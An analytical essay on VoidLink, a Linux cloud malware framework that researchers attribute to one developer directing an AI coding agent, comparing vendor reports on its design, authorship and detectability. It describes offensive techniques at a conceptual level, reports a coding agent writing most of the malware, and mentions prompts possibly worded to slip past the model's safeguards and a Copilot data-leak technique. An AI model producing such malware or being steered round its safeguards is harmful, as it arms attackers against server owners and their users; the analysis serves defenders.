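# VoidLink and AI help for lone malware developers: how the case was received and what it shows

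## What VoidLink is and why its authorship mattered

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux, the operating system behind much of the world's cloud computing. It gives an attacker long-term, hidden access to cloud servers and collects the passwords and keys on them. Researchers at the security company Check Point found samples in December 2025, and Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) first described it publicly on 13 January 2026. It became widely known a week later, when Check Point concluded that one person had probably built it, almost entirely with AI, and called it the first documented case of its kind. How much that conclusion matters depends on what such a framework normally takes to build and what the AI replaced.

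### The parts of a malware framework

An attacker uses a framework of this sort after breaking in by other means, such as a stolen password or a flaw in software that nobody has updated. The attacker then installs an implant, the part of the framework that runs on the victim's machine. The implant periodically checks a server under the attacker's control for tasks, carries them out and sends back the results.

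The machine at the other end is a command-and-control server, which the Center for Internet Security's *Terms & Definitions* describes as a server that sends commands to infected machines. The implant, the server and a dashboard where a human operator can see the compromised machines and give them orders together make up a command-and-control (C2) framework. "VoidLink" can mean either the whole framework or the implant alone. Downing's *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, distinguishes the framework, which generates implants, from the implant, the "agent component" that ends up on the victim's server.

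VoidLink's dashboard runs in a web browser and is in Chinese. One of its screens is a builder, where the operator chooses what a new implant can do and how cautiously it behaves. The operator also sets how often the implant checks in. Checking in every few seconds makes the implant respond faster but produces more traffic for a defender to notice.

Much of what an implant can do comes from plugins, small add-on programs that it loads when the operator wants them. Plugins keep the implant small and let the developer add a new ability without rebuilding it. Check Point Research counted 37 of them in the dashboard, under headings such as reconnaissance, containers and anti-forensics (the removal of traces investigators might use). The collection was a little less broad than that number suggests. In the researchers' catalogue of the plugins they analysed, one is a test that does nothing, another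 would not have worked because its developer had compiled it for a Mac, and three tools appear twice, in an ordinary and a stealthier version. The rest still cover most of what an intruder would want to do on a Linux server.

The last basic term is rootkit. IEEE, the engineering association, traces the word to "root", the most powerful account on a Unix-like system, and "kit", the set of tools an intruder installs after gaining that kind of access. A rootkit hides the intruder's presence. When an administrator lists the programs running on a Linux machine, the list comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps track of every program, file and network connection. A rootkit intercepts this information and removes the entries that would reveal the intruder, so the administrator's tools still work but show an incomplete list.

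### What VoidLink does on a server

Companies that use the cloud rent computers from providers such as Amazon, and often run their software there in containers, which keep each program apart from the rest of the machine. VoidLink's developer designed it for this setting from the beginning. Once installed, the implant detects which of five providers it is running on (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or Tencent) and whether it is inside a container. Check Point Research also found plans to add three more providers. Some of the plugins look for ways out of a container and into the host machine, where they could reach other programs and possibly other teams' data.

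VoidLink mainly collects credentials, including login keys for other servers, passwords, the tokens that let one program use another, and the contents of browsers' password stores. It also takes credentials for Git, the system where most programmers keep their source code. The researchers inferred from this that software engineers might be among the intended targets, since an attacker with an engineer's access can spy on a product or tamper with it before it reaches customers.

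The framework adapts its behavior to the security on each machine it infects. The implant lists the machine's security products, calculates a risk score, and passes the score to its other parts. It then scans the surrounding network slowly if the server is well monitored and faster if it is not. The implant disguises its messages to the control server as ordinary web traffic, and deletes itself if it detects tampering. Check Point's *VoidLink*, a plain-language post that accompanied the first report, describes the framework's purpose as long-term access, surveillance and data collection rather than short-term disruption.

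In January 2026, Check Point described what VoidLink could do but had seen no real-world infections. Many of the samples still contained labels and debugging information that programmers normally remove before release, and a feature for passing messages between infected machines was unfinished. The researchers took the samples for builds of a product that was still in development and changing fast.

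### Why it looked like the work of a team

Analysts rarely see the people who write malware, so they estimate from the program how much knowledge and labour went into it, and from the labour they guess what sort of organisation could have paid for it. VoidLink appeared to have required a lot of both knowledge and labour, which suggested a well-funded organisation.

Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, listed three programming languages in VoidLink: Zig, a rather uncommon one, for the implant; C for the plugins; and Go for the server. Check Point's researchers added React, a toolkit for building web interfaces. Some programmers know all four, but in a software company the kernel specialist and the dashboard designer would usually be different people.

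A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine rather than a single program, which is especially bad for a tool that depends on going unnoticed. Kernels also differ between versions, so a programmer has to compile a kernel module (a piece of code that plugs into the kernel) to fit the version on the target. *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), from the cloud-security company Sysdig, describes how earlier malware handled this. One program carried seven prebuilt rootkits and was useless on kernel versions they didn't cover. Another built its rootkit on the victim's machine, which works only if the right tools are installed there. VoidLink's implant instead reports the kernel version to the control server, which builds a rootkit to match. Sysdig knew of no earlier malware that did this. Designing such a system requires a good understanding of the problem, and someone has to test the results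 on a range of systems.

The server and dashboard also suggested that a business, rather than one person, had built VoidLink. They make the tool easier to use day after day, possibly for people who did not write it, but they do not help it break into a computer. Businesses pay for that kind of work. Talos found that VoidLink recorded every action and had three levels of user, "SuperAdmin", "Operator" and "Viewer". Talos called the framework "defense contractor grade" because of these features, which matter when lawyers or managers oversee an operation and which similar frameworks seldom have. A person working alone has little use for a "Viewer" account. But user roles are standard in business software, and anyone who asked for a professional product might get them without needing them.

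Check Point therefore at first took VoidLink to be the work of professionals. In its plain-language post, the company described "planning and investment typically associated with professional threat actors". Its technical report referred to developers in the plural and suggested that they meant to sell the framework or had built it for a customer. There was a precedent for such a polished product in Cobalt Strike, a legitimate tool that security testers use to imitate attackers and that ransomware groups have widely abused. VoidLink's plugin system resembles it closely enough that Check Point thought it a likely inspiration. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) later stated that VoidLink had initially been assessed as a coordinated effort by several people over months. Splunk's *VoidLink Cloud-Native Linux Malware*, a guide for people who monitor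 networks, echoed the tone by describing the development as "commercial-grade".

It was reasonable to infer the size of the team from the malware, but the inference holds only as long as that much code takes that much labour. If one person with an AI can write a kernel rootkit, a server, a dashboard and many plugins, then elaborate malware becomes weak evidence of who paid for it. Defenders would lose a clue they have relied on to tell well-funded groups from everyone else, and they would face more people able to build such tools. VoidLink's authorship therefore drew more attention than its capabilities.

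### Coding agents and three kinds of uplift

VoidLink's developer used TRAE SOLO, the paid AI coding agent in TRAE, a programming environment from the Chinese company ByteDance. A coding agent has access to the project itself, so it can plan, write files, run them, read the error messages and correct its own mistakes over many steps with limited human input. With a chatbot, the user has to copy the code out of the chat and find out whether it works.

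Agents go off course on large projects if their instructions are vague. One remedy is spec-driven development, which Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the company's second report, identifies as the developer's general approach. The developer specifies what the software should do, makes a plan and breaks it into tasks before the agent writes any code. The tasks are grouped into sprints, which are short, fixed periods of work with their own goals and tests. Each sprint should end with a working version, which the developer saves. If the agent's work in the next sprint is bad, the developer goes back to the saved version. The researchers compared the human's role to that of a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what to build and whether the result is acceptable. The human tests the software, fits the parts together and refines the specification, while the agent writes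 nearly all the code.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available to them. A would-be attacker without AI still has search engines, textbooks, free hacking tools and other criminals who sell their work, so the use of AI to make something does not by itself show uplift. The term also covers at least three different situations, which commentary on VoidLink conflates.

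In one, a novice can now make something they could not have made before, however long they tried, such as a working rootkit. Downing has something like this in mind when warning that implants such as VoidLink reduce "the skill barrier" to making malware that is both functional and hard to detect. The worry is that many more people could make such malware, because novices far outnumber experts. To show that this had happened, an investigator would need to know what the person could do beforehand, which is seldom clear from the malware itself.

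Another possibility is that AI helped an expert work faster. Sysdig thought it most likely that a skilled developer had supplied the design and security knowledge and used AI to speed up the routine parts. If so, the developer could have written the same program without AI, but it would have taken longer. The number of capable attackers would stay the same, but each would produce more, and defenders would have less time between versions. Comparing development times with and without AI would settle whether this account is right.

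VoidLink became famous for the remaining situation, in which one person replaces a team. Check Point Research wrote of a single actor who could plan, build and revise a complex system at a pace that used to require coordinated teams. Such a person may be very good at one part of the job but lacks the other specialists and the hours, and the AI substitutes for both. The person also has no colleagues to pay and manage, and none who might talk to the police. To establish that this happened, an investigator has to show separately that only one person was at work and that the result meets a team's standard.

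The line between an expert who works faster and a person who replaces a team is not sharp, since enough extra speed will eventually do the work of several people. Both are very different from a novice, but Check Point's publications do not make that distinction consistently. In its second report, Check Point wrote that earlier evidence of AI-made malware had come mainly from inexperienced offenders or from programs that largely copied existing open-source tools, and that VoidLink was different because the person directing the AI was capable. Yet in a shorter post for general readers, Check Point warned that AI "lowers the barrier to high-complexity attacks" and, in the same sentence, that it increases the speed and scale of threats. If the barrier is money and staff, this agrees with the report. Many readers will take it to mean skill, however, and VoidLink cannot support that claim because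 its developer was capable.

### The main accounts

Most of what the public knows about VoidLink comes from five security companies that examined its files, infrastructure or source code. The consulting firm Ankura also covered it in its CTIX Flash Update, a short, regular digest of security news for clients that draws mostly on other people's reports. The dates below are publication dates. Ontinue's comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*, and the month for Elastic comes from VPN Central's *VoidLink rootkit uses eBPF and kernel modules to hide deep inside Linux*.

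- 13 January 2026: Check Point Research, first report, on what VoidLink does.
- 16 January 2026: Sysdig, analysis of the loader, implant and rootkit.
- 20 January 2026: Check Point Research, second report, on how the developer made VoidLink.
- 20 January 2026: Ankura (2026), CTIX briefing with an item on VoidLink.
- 23 January 2026: Ankura, CTIX briefing with a second item on VoidLink.
- 9 February 2026: Downing for Ontinue, analysis of the implant.
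- 10 February 2026: Cisco Talos, post on VoidLink and an actor that Talos labels UAT-9921.
- March 2026: Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, analysis of the rootkit's source code.

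## Check Point's two reports: from a team of developers to one person with AI

### A framework at version 3.0

Sven Rath, a security researcher at Check Point, found VoidLink on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see which antivirus products flag it. Rath told the podcast Cybersecurity Today that he was searching there for Linux malware with a rule that picked out rootkit components. The rule mostly caught open-source malware that somebody had compiled and uploaded. VoidLink stood out because it was written in Zig and had far more features than Linux malware usually has. It also contained a label giving its version as 3.0, which Rath took to mean that a large framework had reached its third version without anyone writing about it.

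The malware contained the address of its control server, so Rath could download newer builds from there. Each day's build had more features than the last, and Rath could barely keep up with the analysis. Before leaving for two weeks at Christmas, Rath asked Check Point's threat-intelligence team to keep watching the server.

In the first report, on 13 January, Check Point Research attributed VoidLink to highly skilled "Chinese-affiliated developers" but could not say what the affiliation was. The researchers suspected that the framework had a commercial purpose, partly because its documentation was so thorough, but they could not tell whether it was meant for security testers, criminals or a single customer. Pedro Drimel, who leads Rath's team, told the podcast that the team had also considered a link to a government.

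Check Point had seen no infections, and the copy on VirusTotal did not show whether any had occurred. Malware authors often upload their own work to see whether antivirus products detect it, but a victim might also have uploaded the file. Check Point's later post for general readers, *VoidLink Signals the Start of a New Era in AI-Generated Malware*, stated that VoidLink "was not deployed against victims". That does not follow from having seen no infections, and Cisco Talos later reported victims from as early as September 2025.

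The first report is cautious about VoidLink's purpose and victims, but it uses the plural "developers" without arguing for it. Because there was so much software, the researchers had little reason to think they needed to justify the plural.

### The exposed server

When Rath came back from holiday, the threat-intelligence team had access to VoidLink's dashboard, its source code, 37 plugins and its documentation. The developer had briefly left the dashboard open without a login. The developer had also made the mistake of leaving an open directory on the server, which let anyone who knew the address see and download its files.

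Check Point probably already had much of the leaked material when it published its first report on 13 January. That report has pictures of the dashboard, counts the same 37 plugins and mentions the documentation. Rath told the podcast that the team read the plans, "fell into the trap" and believed that the group of developers described in them was real. The company's change of mind a week later therefore seems to have come at least partly from a second look at files it already had.

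Some of those files came from TRAE, which automatically saves helper files that preserve only parts of what a user has told the AI. The developer had apparently copied them to the server along with the source code. The most useful is a Chinese-language document from the start of the project. According to Check Point, the developer used it to point the AI to an existing C2 framework design in a text file and a small existing codebase. The developer then asked for a summary of the architecture and a technical roadmap, so the developer first used the AI to plan the software. The developer may also have worded parts of the document to get past the model's safeguards, though Check Point could not be sure.

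The server also held a very large work plan in Chinese. It filled eleven folders with files in Markdown, a plain-text format that coding agents read and write easily. The files included schedules, designs, coding rules, progress reports, bug analyses, test results and instructions for installing the finished product. Few software companies document their work so well, and Love, the podcast's host and a former developer, joked that good documentation should have been suspicious in itself.

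### How the three teams disappeared

The earliest planning document, dated 27 November 2025, sets out 20 weeks of sprints for three teams: a Core Team working in Zig, an Arsenal Team in C and a Backend Team in Go. Elsewhere the schedule runs to 30 weeks or more, and Check Point does not explain the difference. The documents looked like they came from an organisation with several specialists and half a year to do the work.

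VoidLink was working months before its planned completion. Teams that started on 27 November and kept to the shorter schedule would have finished in mid-April 2026, three months after Check Point published its first report. But a test report dated 4 December 2025 describes a working program with more than 88,000 lines of code, and by then somebody had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal. Rath's downloads in December also showed new features arriving much sooner than the plan allowed.

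The documents suggested to the researchers that AI, rather than three teams working extraordinarily fast, explained the pace of development. They had the usual marks of a language model: rigid structure, uniform formatting and an exceptional amount of detail. Rath also mentioned their "grandiose statements". The three teams may never have existed, since a model trained on the documents of ordinary software companies could easily include teams and sprints when asked for a professional plan. Check Point concluded that the developer had given this plan to a coding agent, which then did the work assigned to all three teams.

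The plan could still have been an abandoned proposal with little connection to the malware. To rule this out, the researchers compared the source code with the plan's coding rules, which covered details such as file headers. The two matched so closely in conventions and structure that Check Point saw "little room for doubt" that the developer had followed the rules.

The match is good evidence that the plan and the program belong together. It is weaker evidence that an AI wrote the program, because human programmers also follow style guides, and a developer can have an AI write a style guide from finished code. The speed of development makes it unlikely that humans wrote the program. Check Point needed the match, the dates and the TRAE files together to make its case.

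### The replication

Check Point then tried the method itself by giving the recovered plan to an AI agent in TRAE and having it implement the framework sprint by sprint. The researchers used the ordinary version of TRAE rather than the paid SOLO agent because the design was already complete, and they thought any similar coding tool would have worked. The agent followed the developer's coding rules, feature lists and acceptance criteria (the conditions a feature must meet to count as finished), and wrote tests to check its work.

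The agent's code gradually came to resemble VoidLink's real source code in structure and content. Check Point attributed the resemblance to the detailed documents, which left the model little room for interpretation. The choice of model still affected the quality and style of the code.

This makes the account of VoidLink's development much easier to believe. Once such a design exists, a commercially available agent can write most of the code without a team of programmers.

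The replication is weak as an experiment, though. Check Point published a picture of the files after the second sprint, but it does not state how far the researchers went through the plan, how long they took, how they judged the resemblance or whether the result worked on a real server. They also could not repeat the original conditions exactly, because they did not know which model the developer had chosen inside TRAE. The researchers were specialists, and Rath had written malware for companies that pay testers to imitate attackers, so we can learn little from the replication about what a beginner could do with the same files.

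The resemblance is also weaker evidence if the developer's agent revised the specifications during coding, because they would then partly describe the finished program. An agent that followed them would produce something similar whoever had written the original. Some of the recovered documents, such as the bug analyses and progress reports, must date from after the coding began, and Check Point does not say which version of each specification it used.

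The researchers also started from a completed design, so their test could not show who was responsible for that design. The length of the specifications does not show how much the developer contributed either. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced a toolkit for this way of working, in which the user types a general request about what they want and why, and the agent writes the full specification from it. The user then gives some technical direction, and the agent turns it into a plan and a list of tasks.

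Love put this objection to Rath, citing a friend who had let ChatGPT write the specifications for a complicated Linux program. Rath agreed that an AI had helped write VoidLink's specifications, but argued that somebody still had to know which features to ask for. Drimel thought the checks required at each stage also pointed to an experienced developer. Both points are plausible, but an AI can also suggest features and checks. The best evidence would be the text file that the developer gave TRAE at the start, but Check Point writes only that it "likely contained" the initial design.

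Nor could the replication show how many people took part, since a group could have fed the same documents to the same agent.

### AI wrote most of the code

This is the best-supported part of Check Point's conclusion. The TRAE files show that the developer used an AI agent, the coding rules connect the plan to the program, and the replication shows the method can work. Elastic Security Labs later examined a separate collection of VoidLink's rootkit code and also found signs of AI authorship, but judged that a person had tested the code on real systems.

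Some of the developer's mistakes also fit the picture of one person working with AI. The builds still contained debugging information, and anyone who connected to the control server could see that it was VoidLink's. Check Point had first read the debugging information as a sign of unfinished work. Rath later offered another explanation, that the AI believed it was writing legitimate software and so made no effort to disguise it. Both explanations may be right, since an unfinished program written by an AI would look much the same.

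"Almost entirely" is still an impression, because Check Point gives no figure for the share of the code that the AI wrote. Such a figure would be hard to calculate because the developer started with an existing codebase. The researchers describe that codebase as minimal and believe it was later completely rewritten. If so, little of the old code would survive in VoidLink, but many of its ideas might, and nobody has established where those ideas came from.

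### One person directed it

Check Point was less certain that VoidLink had a single developer. The second report's summary applies "likely" to the single individual but not to the AI's authorship, and the post for general readers refers to "what appears to be a single actor". On the podcast, Rath was a little more confident and said the team was "pretty much sure" there was one developer.

The argument for a single developer is mainly by elimination. The researchers had thought a team made VoidLink because of the amount of software, the range of skills and the plan. An AI agent could account for all of these, so there was no longer a reason to suppose that several people were involved. One developer is the simplest explanation and probably the right one. But even without the evidence for three teams, two friends could have made it together, or one developer could have had a colleague who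 tested the results.

To go further, an investigator would want evidence that distinguishes one person from another, such as a record of which account made each change to the code, but Check Point describes no such record. Rath said the team thought the developer had written VoidLink on a MacBook, which is consistent with one person working alone or with a small group in which one member ran the agent. Cisco Talos wrote in February that development "seems to be split into teams" but gave no reason, and it may have been relying on the same AI-written plan.

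Check Point Research dropped the word "likely" in its March digest, which has no new evidence on how many people were involved. In July, its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) attributed VoidLink to "one developer" without qualification.

### It took less than a week

27 November and 4 December are seven days apart. Check Point calls this both "a mere week" and "less than a week", and Rath put it at six days. The difference hardly matters compared with what the developer had at the beginning and end of the week.

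The developer already had a design and some code by 27 November, the date of the earliest plan that Check Point recovered. Check Point therefore goes too far when it writes that one individual probably took the malware "from concept to a working, evolving reality" in the time that followed. The earlier work could have taken anywhere from an afternoon to many months.

The AI agent's release date is consistent with its part of the work starting in late November. *TRAE SOLO* (hunted.space, 2025) records that the agent became available to everyone on 12 November, about two weeks before the earliest plan. TRAE lists a planning mode among the features of that release. A developer who tried the agent when it came out could well have had a plan from it by the 27th.

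The version numbers are odd for a project that was a week or two old. The first sample was labelled 3.0, and 33 of the 35 plugins in Check Point's catalogue have "v3" in their file names. The AI may have picked the number, or the number may refer to something narrower, such as the plugin format. There may also have been earlier versions. Talos thought so, and believed that the recovered plans belonged to version 2.0.

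The week's end date is better supported than its start date. Anyone can alter the date on a file, but the copy on VirusTotal independently confirms that a compiled program existed by about 4 December. Nothing comparable confirms the start date. The figure of 88,000 lines comes from the developer's own test report, and Check Point does not say whether it includes comments and blank lines or whether its researchers recounted the lines.

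By that date VoidLink worked but was unfinished. Rath watched new features arrive for much of December, and some parts were still incomplete in January. In its most careful wording, the second report says the project reached "a first functional implant in under a week". Rath claimed more on the podcast, saying the developer's AI had written the "whole thing" in six days. So did the July report, which says the developer produced the framework in under a week.

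### It was the first such case

In its second report, Check Point called VoidLink "the first evidently documented case" of a new era of AI-generated malware. The report describes VoidLink as a "truly advanced malware framework" that AI wrote almost entirely, probably under one person's direction. "Evidently" seems to mean "with evidence" here, because the report then calls VoidLink the "first evidence based case" of a capable developer using AI in this way.

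The claim is therefore about what investigators have been able to prove. Rath said on the podcast that others had probably made malware in the same way before, but that VoidLink was, to the team's knowledge, the first case in which researchers could see the development files and prove it. The second report ends with the worry that other advanced frameworks may have been built with AI and left no trace of it. Check Point's post for general readers makes the weaker claim that VoidLink is "one of the first known examples", and The Hacker News (2026) likewise called it "one of the first instances".

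Much depends on what "truly advanced" means. Rath said that the team sees malicious scripts written by AI all the time and can often recognise them by their chatty comments and emojis. Check Point did not count earlier malware by inexperienced offenders, such as the group FunkSec, or near-copies of open-source tools. VoidLink clearly goes well beyond a short script, but Check Point gives no criteria for "advanced". Rath told the podcast that VoidLink contained no new technique, but that its engineering and range of features impressed the team. Sysdig rated its originality higher because its server builds rootkits to order.

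Check Point's own catalogue also includes some surprisingly poor plugins. Two almost identical "hello" plugins collect a few basic facts about a machine and look like a programmer's first trials. The plugin that would not have worked because of its Mac build was meant to exploit Dirty Pipe, a well-known Linux flaw, and it also contained unused code. If the developer did use a MacBook, they may have built the plugin on it and never tried it on Linux.

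The plan required tests at every stage, yet a module that could not run on Linux ended up on the dashboard of a Linux framework. The developer evidently did not check everything the AI produced. This also makes it hard to accept the March digest's description of VoidLink as "deployment-ready" without some qualification. Still, professional teams also leave unfinished pieces in their software, and Check Point recorded no faults in most of the plugins.

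## Sysdig and Ontinue: how much was AI and how much was human skill

Check Point could reconstruct how VoidLink was made because it had the developer's files. Sysdig and Ontinue had only the malware, as investigators usually do, so they had to judge from the program how a person and an AI had divided the work. They agreed that an AI had taken part but described the person rather differently.

### Sysdig's estimate

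Sysdig published its analysis on 16 January, when Check Point was still publicly attributing VoidLink to a group of developers. Sysdig put the probability that the developer used AI at all at 70 to 80%. This figure does not measure how much of the code the AI wrote, and Sysdig does not explain how it arrived at it.

Sysdig cited four signs of AI. The debug messages, which help programmers follow what a program is doing, had exactly the same format in every module. The fake web responses that disguise VoidLink's traffic contained the name "John Doe", a placeholder that Sysdig considers typical of the examples in AI training data. Plugins and interfaces carried the same version label, "v3". The response templates covered every possible field, including many that a programmer in a hurry would probably have left out.

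Sysdig found signs of human expertise partly in comments, the notes programmers write in their code. A compiled program normally contains no comments, but one of Sysdig's five samples carried the rootkit's source code so that it could build the rootkit on the victim's machine. The comments were in Chinese, and Sysdig judged them technically precise and not machine-translated. The code also handled a change in version 5.7 of the Linux kernel that had broken a common rootkit technique. VoidLink could resume interrupted downloads and had several fallbacks for when a method failed, which Sysdig attributed to an experienced attacker. Sysdig also thought the choice of Zig was deliberate, because security tools are not yet good at recognising programs written in that language.

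From this Sysdig inferred a skilled Chinese-speaking developer who had left the AI such chores as debug messages and response templates.

The evidence for a human contribution is weaker than it looks. Fluent Chinese comments rule out a foreigner using a translation program, but a language model can write Chinese directly. Four days later, Check Point described planning documents that were also in Chinese and that an AI had apparently written. Elastic Security Labs, which had more of the rootkit's source code, took the Chinese comments in it as a sign of AI because they explain things that no experienced kernel programmer needs explained. Elastic also noted that the workaround for the kernel change had become standard practice through earlier rootkits, so a model could have learned it from them.

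The Hacker News wrote that Check Point's second report backed up Sysdig's hypothesis. The report supported Sysdig's view that the developer had used AI, but contradicted it on how the work was divided. Check Point concluded that the AI had written nearly everything, including the difficult parts.

### Ontinue's missing phase

Rhys Downing's analysis for Ontinue appeared on 9 February, almost three weeks after Check Point announced that an AI had written VoidLink. Downing does not mention the leaked plans but may well have known what to look for, so Ontinue's agreement about AI is weaker independent confirmation than Sysdig's.

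Downing examined a single file, the same one in which Sysdig had found the rootkit's source code, so the two firms' disagreement can't come simply from looking at different versions of VoidLink. Sysdig did, however, have four other samples.

When the implant starts, it logs its progress in numbered phases up to Phase 8, but there is no Phase 7, and two different functions are labelled Phase 5. Downing attributes this to the developer asking the AI for different parts in separate prompts, with nothing to keep the numbering consistent. Downing also pointed to the long debug logs, the rows of equals signs used as dividers, and formal status messages with words such as "successfully". Downing says professional malware developers keep their logs short or cryptic and remove debugging information before they use a program. VoidLink's developer did neither, and Downing concluded that there was "little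 oversight" of what the AI produced.

The numbering is the best stylistic evidence that either firm found, because it is a specific mistake with a plausible cause. But people make it too, since a programmer who deletes step seven may not bother to renumber step eight. Sysdig found a similar inconsistency in two of the rootkit's control channels, where the numbers for the same two commands are swapped, and inferred only that the code for each channel had developed separately.

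Sysdig's findings contain another hint of poor review, which Sysdig does not comment on. In the settings it extracted for machines without security software, the implant's basic delay between check-ins is longer than its maximum delay. Either Sysdig misread the values or nobody on the developer's side noticed the contradiction.

Downing's argument from the logs is less convincing, because it depends on the file being a "production binary", a finished version for real use. Check Point Research had thought that many of the samples were unfinished builds, and a developer who is still testing a program has good reason to keep long logs. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, describes verbose logging as a common feature of code written to demonstrate a technique. But Downing's file has the same name as the one that VoidLink's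 loader requests from the control server, so it may have been ready for use.

### How far style can be trusted

The signs that both firms relied on have some basis. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-written files contain more comments on average than human-written ones. But this average difference may reveal little about a single program, because many human programmers also comment heavily.

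Several of VoidLink's traits have ordinary explanations. Software teams use templates and style guides to make their labels and messages uniform. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security, told Zorz (2026) in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* that malware authors have long copied example code from the internet and left its placeholder names in. This could explain "John Doe" without any AI. Kaye regards uniform, well-spelled log messages as a sign of AI, but cautioned that not all code with such features comes from a model.

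The security company ReliaQuest warns that tidy formatting and heavy commenting, which used to suggest a disciplined attacker, can now just as easily point to AI. Check Point at first mistook VoidLink's thorough documentation for a sign of a commercial product.

To turn such signs into a probability, an analyst needs to know how often they occur in AI-written and human-written code. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of AI-written programs and 20% of human-written ones have perfectly uniform debug messages. Finding such messages would triple the odds that AI wrote the program. An analyst who began at even odds would end at 75%, the middle of Sysdig's 70 to 80% range, but one who began at 10% would reach only 25%. Four signs of that strength would multiply the odds by 81 if they were independent. They probably aren't, since one strict style guide could produce the uniform messages, the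 identical labels and the complete templates. Neither Sysdig nor Ontinue gives a starting probability or an error rate, so readers cannot tell how reliable Sysdig's estimate is.

*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to identify AI-written code. The researchers ran it on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when AI assistants were not yet in wide use. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of whole files, but about 9 to 10% of short blocks of code and 17% of individual lines. The researchers warn against presenting highlighted passages to a reviewer as proof. This matters for VoidLink because an analyst who points to a few log messages or a placeholder name is also arguing from small pieces of code.

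The detector also missed many AI-written files. In a separate test, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files, the basic version caught 47% of the files that an AI had written or altered. Without the comments, it caught only 21%. Most malware reaches analysts in compiled form, which lacks the comments and much of the other information such a detector relies on.

VoidLink is also a hard case because a person and an AI probably both shaped it. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on two million code samples from people and 77 models. The detector that was best at separating human, AI, mixed and deliberately disguised code recognised only 39% of the mixed samples and classified 58% as purely AI-written. All the detectors also mistook certain human-written samples for AI, and when the researchers read these, they found none of the usual traits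 of a model. The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of software, and the benchmark includes neither Zig nor a malware category.

Experienced analysts may do better than these programs, since they can consider what code is for and where it came from, but nobody has published a comparable test of analysts on malware. Sysdig was right that VoidLink's developer had used AI, but one correct answer does not show how often the method works.

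A developer who wants to hide AI use can also remove most of these traces by deleting the log messages, renaming the placeholders, or asking the model to write in another style. Someone could add such traces to mislead investigators, although nothing suggests that VoidLink's developer did. The traces are therefore most useful when the developer doesn't care whether anyone finds them.

Leftovers from a particular tool are much better evidence of AI use than style is. The security company Arctic Wolf found malware that still contained the numbered citation markers that the DeepSeek chatbot adds when it searches the web. A human programmer would be very unlikely to type those by accident. VoidLink's equivalent is the set of helper files from TRAE, which neither Sysdig nor Ontinue had.

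### How skilled was the developer?

Sysdig's reading supports the idea that AI helped an expert work faster, while Ontinue's leans towards the idea that it helped a novice. Downing wrote that the barrier to producing malware this capable "has dropped" and that defenders should expect more such malware.

Nothing in the file, including the evidence Ontinue cites, shows what this developer could have written without AI. A missing Phase 7 suggests that the developer was careless or busy, but that could also be true of an expert.

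A better argument for Ontinue's view is that if VoidLink works well and no human read the code closely, much of the skill in it must have come from the model. But the developer could also have contributed by writing a good specification and running the program to see whether it worked. The leaked plans and Elastic's evidence both suggest that such testing took place. It would not have caught a wrongly numbered log message, because the program runs just as well with one, so the developer may have tested the program a great deal while reading very little of its code.

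Elastic's view lies between the other two. It imagined someone with "moderate Linux knowledge" who understands what a rootkit has to do but could not write one unaided, and who builds one by running the AI's code and reporting the errors back to it. That would be real uplift in skill, though for someone who already knew a fair amount. Elastic could see more of how the code developed than Sysdig or Ontinue, but it too was inferring the developer's ability from the finished work.

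The evidence, including Check Point's files, favours Ontinue on how much of the code came from AI. It also partly supports Sysdig's belief that the developer knew the field, mainly because, as Rath said, somebody had to know what to ask for. It is unknown whether that person could have written the rootkit alone. Linking the developer to earlier malware would be the most direct way to find out, but no one has done so.

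Neither firm tried to establish how many people worked on VoidLink, so their analyses don't help assess the better-known claim that one person did the work of a team. Sysdig's post describes "a skilled Chinese-speaking developer" in the scenario it considers most likely, but refers to "developers" elsewhere. Ontinue refers to "the author". Coding style would be a poor guide to the number of people, since a model can make several people's code look alike.

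### VoidLink remained detectable

Sysdig also found that existing tools could detect VoidLink, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Traditional antivirus software looks for files that resemble known malware. It has few VoidLink files to check, because the implant runs in memory without being saved to disk and the server builds rootkits on demand. But the implant still has to make requests to the operating system, including some in combinations that ordinary programs rarely need. Falco, a free monitoring program, has a default rule that covers one of these combinations.

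Sysdig sells monitoring software, so it benefits from this conclusion. The company describes which of VoidLink's actions its rules should catch, but gives no test results from a monitored machine. VoidLink also checks for Falco by name and changes its behavior if it finds it. An alert of this kind comes only after the intruder is on the server, so someone has to respond quickly.

Studies of other malware support the same conclusion. Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files with signs of AI use and found that signature-based antivirus products had missed 39% of them at the time of collection. When it ran samples in a laboratory, their behavior still left traces that a defender could see. Unit 42 examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and likewise concluded that AI affects how someone writes malware, "not how it executes". Only 12 of these turned up on its customers' computers, and its products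 detected all 12. This is limited evidence, because Unit 42 started from samples that somebody had already identified, which excluded any malware that everyone had missed. The customer data also end in June 2025, months before the first known VoidLink sample.

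## Ankura CTIX and the press: how the finding was retold

Sysdig and Ontinue wrote for specialists who could examine VoidLink themselves. Other people heard about it from news articles and digests such as Ankura's CTIX Flash Update, whose writers mostly had no source but Check Point's account. Much of this coverage was accurate, but its errors usually overstated how certain or general Check Point's finding was.

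### Ankura's two briefings

Ankura first covered VoidLink on Tuesday 20 January, the day Check Point published its second report, but the item contains nothing from that report. Ankura described VoidLink as a modular, stealthy framework for controlling cloud servers and told clients that nobody had yet seen it in an attack. The heading mentions AI only because the item also covers Reprompt, a technique that got Microsoft's Copilot assistant to reveal users' data.

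Ankura's version, though cautious, presented VoidLink as an example of what "cybercriminals" were developing, although Check Point Research had left open whether it was for security testers, criminals or a single customer. Ankura also mentioned long-term espionage as a possible use, which would suggest a different sort of owner.

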